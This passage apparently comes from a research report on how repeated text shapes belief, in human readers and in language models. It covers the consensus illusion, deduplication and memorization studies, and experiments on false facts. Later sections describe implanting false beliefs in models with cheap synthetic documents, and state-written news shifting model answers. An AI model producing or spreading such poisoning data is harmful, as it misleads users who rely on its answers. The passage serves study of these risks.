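| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, only people who had said separate sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
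| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Participants could pick out the experts they had read about, and the result was the same among those who identified every source correctly, so it was not simply due to a failure to notice the repeated name. The essays also ruled out the explanation that four articles persuade because they contain more facts, since every favourable essay contained the same six facts and participants knew that the students had to cite their sources.

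Asking about sources before the rating made some difference. When Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings in that experiment, the ratings from people who read about one source fell between those of the other two groups. A repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

Before the fourth experiment, participants said which they would find more believable, articles citing separate sources or articles citing the same one. Half chose separate sources, 16% chose the same source, and 33% saw no difference. The people who chose separate sources still gave a single source much of the weight they gave four. The six-point gap between those who saw one source and those who saw four was not statistically significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

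The bear story was an exception, because when all the favourable articles quoted the same student who had seen it, their readers were barely more confident than people who had read one article on each side. People therefore don't always go by the number of articles. They may discount repetition more readily when a claim rests on someone having witnessed an event, which takes less judgement than making an economic forecast.

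### Making independence visible

Four economists who make the same forecast may all have used the same government figures. In 2022, Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes tested whether people assume something like this. Their university in Australia, UNSW, describes the experiments in *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* The researchers first repeated the tax-policy study and found the same illusion. When they told some participants that the separate sources had used different data and methods, those participants found the sources more convincing than one repeated source.

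The team then showed 200 people invented Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country. Some participants saw posts citing several pollsters, and others saw posts citing one pollster repeatedly. The several pollsters had clearly collected their data separately, and participants found them more convincing than the single pollster. A larger version with 365 people gave the same result, whether news outlets or individuals had posted the polls. Participants still gave the repeated poll some extra weight.

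To study differences between people, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, had 78 American adults each judge 60 real claims after reading posts from people who disagreed, agreed independently or agreed by relying on shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the consensus, and most people were insensitive to whether it was independent. According to Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, only 23% consistently preferred independent agreement. A group average can therefore show a small preference for independence that most members don't share.

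Connor Desai and colleagues also tested whether the illusion lasts when people see more than four reports. Participants read one post for and one against genetically modified crops, then three more sets of three posts in favour. Each post came from a different news outlet. One group saw a new expert in every post, and the other saw the same expert throughout. Confidence rose by a similar amount in both groups after the first set. It then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. This happened in an experiment with 132 people and in another with 146 that used posts against the crops.

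This fits earlier work on repetition alone. Lisa Fazio and colleagues showed people trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks, and the gain in belief shrank after five to ten repetitions. But the crop experiments covered only one topic and excluded people who misremembered the experts in certain ways, including anyone in the one-expert group who picked more than two names. These people were the most likely to have missed the repetition, so ordinary readers may distinguish the two cases less well.

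### Neglect or reasonable inference

These results may arise because people neglect dependence and respond to the amount of repetition, or because they reasonably treat repetition as evidence about the people repeating the claim. For example, if several news outlets quote the same economist, they may have chosen the best-qualified one. Ransom, Perfors and Stephens (2021), in *Social meta-inference and the evidentiary value of consensus*, point out that when several people give the same argument, each may have decided separately that it was the most compelling, or they may all have read the same thing. A reader usually can't tell which of these happened.

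Ransom and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how many people agree from the effect of how many arguments they make. They asked 344 people about 20 topics, such as whether narcissists are more political. Participants rated a claim, read replies to it and rated it again. Four replies always took one side, and none, one or four took the other. The four replies on the first side came from either one person or four people, and they either made one argument in different words or made several arguments.

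The number of posts on each side shifted ratings the most, nearly twice as far as the number of people did. Using different arguments made little difference and, if anything, slightly weakened the effect.

Neglect is the better explanation for the effect of repetition by one person. Four people giving the same argument could reasonably be more persuasive than four people giving different ones if each had chosen the argument for its strength. But that reasoning can't explain why one person making the same point four times was also at least as persuasive as one person making four different points, because nobody else chose that argument. The findings of Weaver's team and of Pillai and Fazio are hard to explain this way for the same reason. Someone who repeats a claim might seem especially sure of it, but when Pillai and Fazio asked why people had shared the headlines, only 11.5% of participants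 suggested that the sharers believed them or thought them accurate.

The experiments with articles and polls give more support to the view that people draw reasonable inferences. People discounted the articles about the bear, and they preferred separate pollsters when they knew that the pollsters had gathered their own data. In other experiments by Connor Desai's team, participants often wrote that a frequently cited expert must be especially credible. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) also found that people inferred accuracy from agreement less strongly when those who agreed shared a systematic bias. Its six experiments had 1,197 British participants.

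Even so, trust in the outlets' choice of expert explains only why one expert quoted four times is more persuasive than the same expert quoted once. As the table of copying sites shows, choosing a good source can give a claim at most the weight of one careful report, not that of four experts who worked separately. People who rated the two cases equally must also have assumed that the four experts shared data, or have ignored the difference. The ratings did differ when participants were told that the sources used different data, which suggests that the assumption accounts for part of the effect. Ignoring the difference remains a plausible explanation for the rest among people who had just said that separate sources were more believable.

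Agency stories and articles shared between sister papers make up much of the copied news, and the defence of repetition is weaker for them because newspapers often reprint them without assessing the particular claim. A newspaper that subscribes to an agency has judged the agency reliable, but a reader who already trusts the agency learns nothing more about a story from seeing it reprinted.

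## Duplicated text in training data and what models memorize, from 2021

Each time a passage appears in pretraining, the training program adjusts the model to make that passage more probable. It measures how badly the model predicted each next word, a quantity called the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to change the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss fastest, and makes a small change in that direction. A second copy produces almost the same gradient, so the program moves the model in nearly the same direction again.

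Suppose ten training documents contain the words "The bridge opened in", and nine continue with 1931 and one with 1934. The loss on each year is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 1931 probability p and 1934 the rest, the total loss is −9 log p − log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.9. The result is the same whether nine historians each looked up the date or eight of the nine sites copied the other one. A real model must fit billions of other passages with the same parameters, so it only approaches this minimum.

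Most experiments on duplicated training text measure memorization, a model's ability to reproduce passages of that text. Reproducing a passage is different from asserting what it claims. A model might complete a hoax article word for word from its opening line and still call the story false when a user asks about it. It might also state a claim even if it can't quote any page that contains it.

### What changed when researchers removed the copies

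Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, examined four English datasets. One was C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but it still contained 61,036 copies of one garbled 61-word sentence recommending wedding designs.

The team removed copies in two ways. The exact method joined the whole dataset into one long string and sorted every suffix, meaning the text from a given position to the end. Sorting put repeated passages next to each other, so one pass through the list found every repetition. The method then deleted repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. The fuzzy method used MinHash to find similar documents, checked each match by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, and kept one document from each group.

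| Dataset | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in repeated 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| One Billion Word (single sentences of news) | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.4% | 2.8% |

Many of the near-duplicates in the news datasets were the same article on several sites. The two copies in one pair differed only at the start, where one had the place name "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other had "(AP)", for the Associated Press.

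Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters (internal numbers) on the original C4 and on each cleaned version, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. After one pass through the training data, 1.9% of the tokens written by the model trained on the original C4 were in 50-token passages copied from that data. The figure was 0.19% for the model trained on the data after fuzzy deduplication and 0.14% for the one trained after exact deduplication. The models trained on cleaned data predicted new text at least as well as the model trained on the original.

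The team found no disadvantages to removing duplicates in its measurements but named one it had not studied. Text that credits a source is often identical across documents, so deleting repeated passages could remove the credit but keep the content. A model trained on what remains would then learn the claim without its source.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that, on average, models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model that matched its training data exactly would generate it only ten times as often. The rise can be this steep because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Raising the probability of each token in a 100-token passage by 7% makes the passage almost 900 times as likely. Deduplication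 cut the amount of training text that a model emitted by a factor of about 20.

Despite this steep growth, models generate duplicated sequences much less often than perfect memorization would predict, according to the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025). They almost never generate rare sequences.

### Model size and the length of the prompt

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, tested memorization more directly. They gave a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. They tested the four models in the GPT-Neo family, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from The Pile, the public collection those models were trained on. Copied passages are rare in a random sample, so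 the team selected passages that had from two to about 900 copies.

The share of memorized passages rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The largest model completed 33% of the chosen passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt, so a short prompt can miss memorized text. To check that the passages weren't just easy to guess, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

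These percentages are high because the sample was full of heavily copied text. From a random sample, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile.

Carlini and colleagues' results for other models varied much more. In T5, a family trained to fill in missing words, larger models also memorized more, but a 3-billion-parameter version memorized only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for the GPT-Neo model of about that size. Models trained on Lee's deduplicated data memorized 1.2% of the passages that had occurred fewer than 35 times in the original, compared with 3.6% without deduplication. Deduplication didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies, and Carlini and colleagues suspected that it had missed some of the copies.

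*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026), which studies models that learn to fill gaps in text, also calls repetition "one of the clearest predictors of memorization". According to the 2025 survey, researchers don't yet know whether repetition has the same effect on different kinds of text, such as code and prose.

### What repetition costs

Copies also use up training that could have gone to new text. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on text that was 90% unique and 10% repeats of a small sample. When the sample was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, an 800-million-parameter model predicted new text about as well as a model half its size or smaller trained without the repeats.

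Repeated data did the most damage at a middling number of repeats. A large sample repeated a few times did little harm, as did a tiny sample repeated thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in between, the model can memorize the sample but needs much of its capacity to do so. Repetition also damaged the more general skill of copying text from the prompt, which they tested by having models continue a paragraph from *Harry Potter* that the prompt had already repeated several times. With only 3% repeated data, some models did this as badly as normal models a third of their size, although their general predictions were only slightly worse.

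Every model in that study processed 100 billion tokens, which was too few for the large models and too many for the small ones by the standards developers adopted soon afterwards. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) with training lengths matched to model size, and again found a peak at intermediate levels of repetition.

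| Model size | Most damaging number of repeats | Computation wasted at that number |
|---|---|---|
| 34 million parameters | about 1,400 | 19% |
| 344 million parameters | about 155 | 33% |

The last column compares each model with one trained on unique text. At its worst, the larger model predicted no better than a model trained on unique text with two-thirds of the computation. Loss rose by only a few per cent in these cases, but models improve so slowly with extra training that making up a small difference takes a lot of computation.

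The number of repeats that did the most damage fell almost in proportion as models got larger. If the trend continued, that number would be about six for a model with 10 billion parameters, though Chudnovsky and colleagues caution against using the trend for exact predictions about very large models. They tested only exact repeats of whole documents.

Repeating the entire dataset has a different effect from duplicating parts of it. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Muennighoff and others that up to about four passes through a dataset work almost as well as training on new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repeated tokens as still teaching the model something but adding a growing penalty that is steeper for larger models.

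### Copies with some words changed

Kandpal's and Carlini's teams counted only exact copies in their memorization studies. Kandpal's team called near-duplicates an open problem, and *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) showed that near-duplicates also affect the earlier measurements. Almost 30% of the duplicated sequences in The Pile had at least one other version with at most four tokens replaced. For about 10%, there were as many altered copies as exact ones, so counting exact copies captured only half of the times the model had seen the sequence.

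In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye measured how much an altered copy contributes to memorization. They inserted artificial 100-token passages into the training data of existing small models, along with altered copies of each. They tested how well an outsider could tell, from the probabilities the model gave to each token, which passages had been in the data. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the passages equally easy to identify. If ten altered copies have the same effect as six exact ones, each altered copy is worth 0.6 of an exact copy.

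| How the copy differs from the original | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 10% of token pairs in reverse order | 0.53 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
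| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

These figures are for GPT-Neo 1.3B. Three other models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results when the team replaced tokens.

Shared wording mattered far more than shared meaning. The paraphrases kept the meaning, yet each was worth less than a copy with 15 random tokens, which was worth 0.43. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept an average of 73 of the original 100 tokens, while Llama's kept 37, which probably explains much of the difference between them. In Imperial College London's article about the research, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, Ntumba (2026) wrote that "partially modified or reworded" text can count for nearly as much as exact copies. This is true of light edits but not of the paraphrases.

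Shilov and colleagues also looked for altered copies in SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times, scanned 5% of the data and extrapolated. Each sequence had about 4,000 altered versions within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Removing every repeated 50-token passage, as some developers do, would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. These sequences were picked for their many exact copies, so a typical sentence would have far fewer altered versions.

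A model would therefore be less able to recite a press release rewritten for twenty websites than one reprinted on all twenty, but it may learn more about the subject from the rewrites. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the gradients that models compute for 1,000 documents with the gradients for altered versions, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In smaller models, the gradients were similar mainly when the texts shared surface features such as language. As models became more capable, a document and its translation produced increasingly similar gradients.

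Kazdan and colleagues use this to estimate how much variety a set of documents gives the model. For n texts that all say the same thing in different words, the effective number follows the formula that Clemen and Winkler derived for estimates with correlated errors:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is roughly the share of the gradient that comes from the meaning and not from the wording. If ρ is 0.5, 100 rewrites provide only about as much variety as two unrelated texts. But training does not discount the rewrites accordingly. The shared part of the gradient pushes the model in the same direction 100 times, while the parts that depend on wording tend to cancel out.

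This is evidence about gradients. The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to treat rewrites as duplicates, so it used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. Shilov's team also notes that its models were small and that larger ones trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

### Why removing every copy can hurt

According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), most developers of large models who described their data had deduplicated it in some way. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues expected more deduplication to give better models when they built FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). They started from 96 snapshots of the web that Common Crawl had made since 2013 and used MinHash to remove near-duplicates across all of them, working backwards from the newest.

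Deduplicating all the snapshots together reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots. Models trained on the result were only slightly better than models trained on the original data, and much worse than models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier dataset. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on those matched the RefinedWeb models.

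To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the 10% that had survived and another on the text they had removed, which they first deduplicated. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages.

As a simplified example, suppose each of 90 snapshots contains the same 50 lasting pages and 50 throwaway pages that appear in no other snapshot. Lasting pages then make up half of the text. If the program keeps only one copy of each page across all the snapshots, 50 lasting pages and 4,500 throwaway ones remain, and the lasting pages' share drops to 1.1%. The oldest snapshot keeps only its throwaway pages, because newer snapshots also contain the lasting ones.

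Staying online for years is thus a rough sign of quality, since someone has kept paying for the site and the crawler has kept finding the page, while many spam pages disappear. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) noted that snapshots overlap because the crawler returns to addresses whose content hasn't changed. Very large groups of copies, by contrast, tend to be licences, templates and filler text. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies. *DataComp-LM* (2024) made a similar conjecture after finding that many duplicates left in its own dataset did no apparent harm.

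Some later datasets remove the copies but keep the count. Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) deduplicated 99 snapshots and 14 other sources together for *TxT360*, and stored information that lets developers weight documents differently. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model trained partly on this collection. Its developers included a document three times if it had 2 to 5 copies, five times if it had up to 100, eight times if it had up to 1,000, and ten times if it had more. They chose these weights by judgement and small experiments, because they considered duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality".

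Studies disagree about how well the number of copies of a document indicates its quality. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) found that documents with more copies were often better in the developers' own tests, but the developers treated the count as one signal among many. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which extended the FineWeb team's work to over 1,000 languages, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found that the most-copied documents were generally of lower quality. They improved their models by combining the count with other signs of quality when deciding which documents to repeat. These results are compatible if quality rises with the first copies and falls again among the huge groups of templates. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) also supports repeating good documents deliberately, but a program trained to judge quality picked them better than duplicate counts did.

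### What a duplicate count can't show

These experiments measure data quality by how well a model trained on the data does on standard tests. Some of the tests ask factual questions, so data that raises the scores probably contains more correct statements on average. But a particular claim isn't necessarily true because the page containing it has many copies. A false statement can stay online for years if nobody corrects it, as the invented name for the coati did on Wikipedia.

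The count also mixes repeated snapshots of a page that its owner left online with copies of a text that different publishers printed. The table shows how many times a claim would enter the training data under four policies, assuming that the program catches every reprint and misses every rewrite.

| Where the claim appears | No deduplication | Deduplication within each snapshot | Deduplication across all snapshots | K2-V2's weights | Origins |
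|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page, unchanged in 50 snapshots | 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| The same text on 50 sites in one snapshot | 50 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 rewrites of one press release in one snapshot | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 50 separate investigations in one snapshot | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

No policy distinguishes between the last two rows. Metales and colleagues' test on rewritten news articles showed that the assumption about rewrites is realistic. Even the policies that handle reprints well do so for efficiency, and their developers change the weights whenever another setting improves test scores.

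Deduplication is still standard, but *Hubs or Fringes* (2026) points out that most methods for choosing training data judge each document separately and ignore its relations to others. It proposes using the links between websites to choose documents. That would bring back the kind of signal that search engines use, which is vulnerable to groups of sites with the same owner. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (October 2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, describes removing exact copies first and then fuzzy ones. Its developers also gave less weight to machine-made translations and rewrites, and left them out of the best-quality portion of the data. This can reduce the influence of rewrites that developers know to be synthetic, but a rewritten press release on an ordinary news site isn't labeled as a rewrite.

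## Repeated training documents and what models assert, from 2022

Experiments on memorization don't show how often a claim must appear in training text before a model gives it as an answer. One of the first large studies of that question used trivia questions with known answers.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They ran a program for about three weeks to tag the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text. The count is loose, because a document can mention both without saying that Dante was born in Florence. The team read a sample of 300 counted documents and found that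 33% contained enough information to answer the question they were counted for, and another 27% had some relevant information.

Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not inherently harder.

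To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the web collection that Lee's team had deduplicated. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every relevant document and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had had few, which both models mostly got wrong. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also had less training, which made it slightly worse overall and may explain a small part of the drop.

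A reprint adds as much to the count of relevant documents as a separate piece of research does. Few documents in C4 had near-duplicates, so most of the relevant documents must have used different words. But different wording doesn't make them independent, since nearly everyone who writes about Dante's birthplace got it from an earlier book.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that different training collections cover the same facts to similar degrees. They ranked the questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings from any two collections had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97. Models trained on different collections would therefore tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a second chatbot's agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

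### Training on contradictions of known facts

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when new training text contradicts facts that a model already answers correctly. They used continued pretraining, which updates a finished model by training it on more text. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The team chose 52 basic facts and gave each a plausible false alternative. For example, the false versions named the tiger as the fastest animal instead of the cheetah, and called the rubber object in hockey a ball instead of a puck. The team wrote each version in several styles, including encyclopedia, news report and forum post, and varied the share of false statements in the training text.

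| Share of training statements that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, and about 64% at most |

The ranges cover the four model sizes. Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Of the rest, roughly a tenth were false in the first row, a little over 40% in the second and about four-fifths or more in the third. So the answers roughly followed the mix of statements in the training text, much as the earlier example of the bridge's opening date would predict. The models' previous training did little to preserve the correct answers.

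The models' preferences typically stayed the same over long stretches of training and then shifted quickly to the false answer. When every statement was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. The shifts may look more abrupt than they were because the measure records only which of the two answers the model rates as more probable. If the probability of a false answer rose smoothly from 40% to 60%, the model's preference would appear to flip all at once.

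Early in training, the models could produce justifications for the false answers. One gave helium's atomic number as 4, with the explanation that helium has four protons. Later they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repeated text and fragments. The correct answers had not entirely disappeared, because Churina and colleagues restored them in up to 56.8% of cases by copying internal values from the original model into an altered one. Questions in Russian produced fewer clear switches to the false answer and more answers that matched neither the correct answer nor the false one.

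The training text was far more concentrated than in an ordinary update, consisting only of statements about these facts, with several hundred passages on each. The experiment shows that repetition can make a model replace a well-established fact, but not how much repetition this would take on the open web.

### Number, variety and plausibility of the documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could deliberately change a model's factual beliefs, which might help with AI safety. They used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and mixed the false documents with ordinary web pages. They counted a claim as a belief if the model used it in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

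Researchers trained a model on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, set in a world where the claim was true. One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The trained model applied such claims in tasks that did not mention them, such as writing code for a smart oven, and it often defended them through four rounds of argument with another model. Telling it that its recent training had included something false lowered its agreement with the claims only slightly. The team also used this method to train a smaller model that reasons at length before answering. In one case, that model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

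The team then changed the documents to find out what had made the training work.

| What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of documents, from 500 to 40,000 | The false claim usually took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. The least plausible claims gained from having more. |
| Fewer distinct documents, each repeated more often, with the same amount of training | More plausible claims took hold just as well. With 2,000 documents instead of 40,000, agreement with one blatantly false claim fell from 80% to 50%. |
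| Variety of the instructions for writing the 40,000 documents | Variety made little difference to direct questions, but greatly increased the model's use of the claim in indirect tasks. |
| Clearer statements of the claim, with fewer contradictions | The claim took hold much better. |
| More realistic documents, without leftovers such as "[Name Here]" | This mattered much less. |

The second row is the closest to a direct test of copying. With the total amount of training held constant, it compares 40,000 different documents with 2,000 documents that each appear 20 times. For claims that were not blatantly false, the repetition did not make training less effective, so the total number of exposures mattered more than the number of different texts. The third row gives similar evidence about rewrites. In the least varied set, all 40,000 documents paraphrased a single description, and the model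 still gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as it did after more varied training.

The more probability the model assigned to a false answer before training, the better the claim tended to take hold. On most tests, this initial probability accounted for about 60% of the variation among the 24 claims. Invented news from after the model's training data ended was among the easiest to implant, since nothing in that data contradicted it. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law was fragile. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Repetition therefore has the most effect where the model has learned little else about a subject, as in a data void.

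The threshold of 2,000 to 10,000 documents doesn't apply to the web. In the experiment, synthetic documents made up half of the training documents and came after all the model's earlier training. Ten thousand documents of 500 tokens each make 5 million tokens, which would be one token in 3 million in a collection the size of FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens. But the documents are cheap to produce. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 for the 40,000 documents on each claim, and estimated that a cheaper model could write them for $16.

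### Whether a credible source counts for more

Slocum and colleagues cite two earlier suggestions about what determines which claim a model adopts when its training documents conflict. Cheongwoong Kang and Jaesik Choi (2023) pointed to how often each claim appears. If frequency were the only factor, a thousand careless pages would outweigh ten careful ones. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others, in work first posted the same year, suggested that models may learn to give more weight to documents that look reliable. For example, if documents with a certain feature had usually been useful earlier in training, a model might learn more from later documents with that feature. Training would then weight documents somewhat as PageRank weights votes, without any developer having to assign the weights.

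Slocum and colleagues looked for such an effect by rewriting their documents in several ways. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and signs of credibility. The three versions worked equally well. Replacing technical language with everyday words made the documents less effective on some tests, but it also made them more generic, so the team couldn't tell which change was responsible.

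This doesn't rule out the kind of learning that Krasheninnikov's team described. In each run, all the synthetic documents supported the same false claim and had the same kind of source, so no run set a few credible sources against many careless ones. The test suggests that a famous name in a document adds little when the other documents already agree with it. A network of sites might therefore influence a model just as much with invented experts as with famous ones.

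### State-written news in a public training collection

These experiments used text made for the purpose. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) studied a case that already existed on the web. It reports six connected studies, five of them on China. The Chinese government sends articles to newspapers to print, and the team calls these articles scripted news. Earlier research had identified about 530,000 of them by tracing newspaper articles to government scripts. The team added nearly 200,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

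They searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training collection drawn from Common Crawl, which has 189 million documents in Chinese. A program compared five-word sequences and counted two documents as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.2. For two texts of equal length that repeat no sequence, this means sharing at least a fifth of their sequences, a much looser test than the 60% that Metales and colleagues required for copied news. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86% of the pairs showed copying from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

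The program matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share ranged from 3% to 24% among documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather. The matches outnumbered pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site by about 41 to 1. When the team also counted copies of Wikipedia on other sites, by searching for its text in the same way as the state material, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

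Only 12.2% of the matches came from addresses the team could identify as Chinese government or news sites, although their list probably missed some. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Beijing committee of the Communist Party, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million. The top ten also included the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who excluded official sites would therefore leave most of this text in place. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, described the process in UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* as "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages".

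The makers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates, but the matches remained, most of which shared only some passages with the state articles. Many web pages combined several pieces of content. Others may have used standard official phrases without copying any particular article, and Waight and colleagues think this was probably more common. So the 3.1 million documents are not all reprints, though much of their shared wording has one origin.

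### Extra training on scripted and unscripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining with Chinese text. They used three sets of documents:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
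- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, without the state material

The team trained each version of the model on 64,000 examples and saved a copy after every 6,400. They gave every copy the same short training, mostly in English, in how to answer questions, then asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether the copy's answer or the original model's was more favourable to China, so a score of 50% would mean no change.

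After the first 6,400 scripted examples, the score was almost 80%. All three sets of documents raised it, scripted news the most and general web text the least. With all 64,000 examples, the versions gave different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes. The one trained on unscripted news described China's system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country.

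Training in Chinese also affected answers in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese training text. The main results held when the team repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1. The effect was smaller when the question-answering training was also in Chinese.

The score measures how often an answer was more favourable, but not by how much. The extra documents also came after the model's other training, and models tend to retain recent text better, whereas a commercial developer would mix the same articles into a far larger collection. The experiment therefore shows that state-written text can shift a model's answers, but not how large the shift is in any commercial model.

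### Commercial models, in 2024 and 2026

Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for indirect signs that commercial models had been trained on state media. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material and of about as many phrases from other Chinese web text. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed the other phrases. The state phrases were harder to guess, since only 6% of their openings had a single known continuation, compared with 44% for the others.

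They also asked models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who saw each pair of answers translated into one language, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. With another model as the judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 73% of cases for GPT-3.5, 84% for the larger GPT-4o, 69% for Claude Sonnet and 88% for the larger Claude Opus. The pattern was the same for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

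A difference between languages could have other causes. Chinese writers may favour their own country without direction from the state, and censorship removes critical text as well as adding favourable text. In the pretraining experiment, scripted news had a stronger effect than other Chinese text, which is some evidence that state articles contribute to the difference. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap in a commercial model comes from them.

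The last of the six studies covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. In countries with less press freedom, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom also differ in many other ways. The pattern did not appear when the team asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so it does not reflect a general tendency towards favourable answers in those languages.

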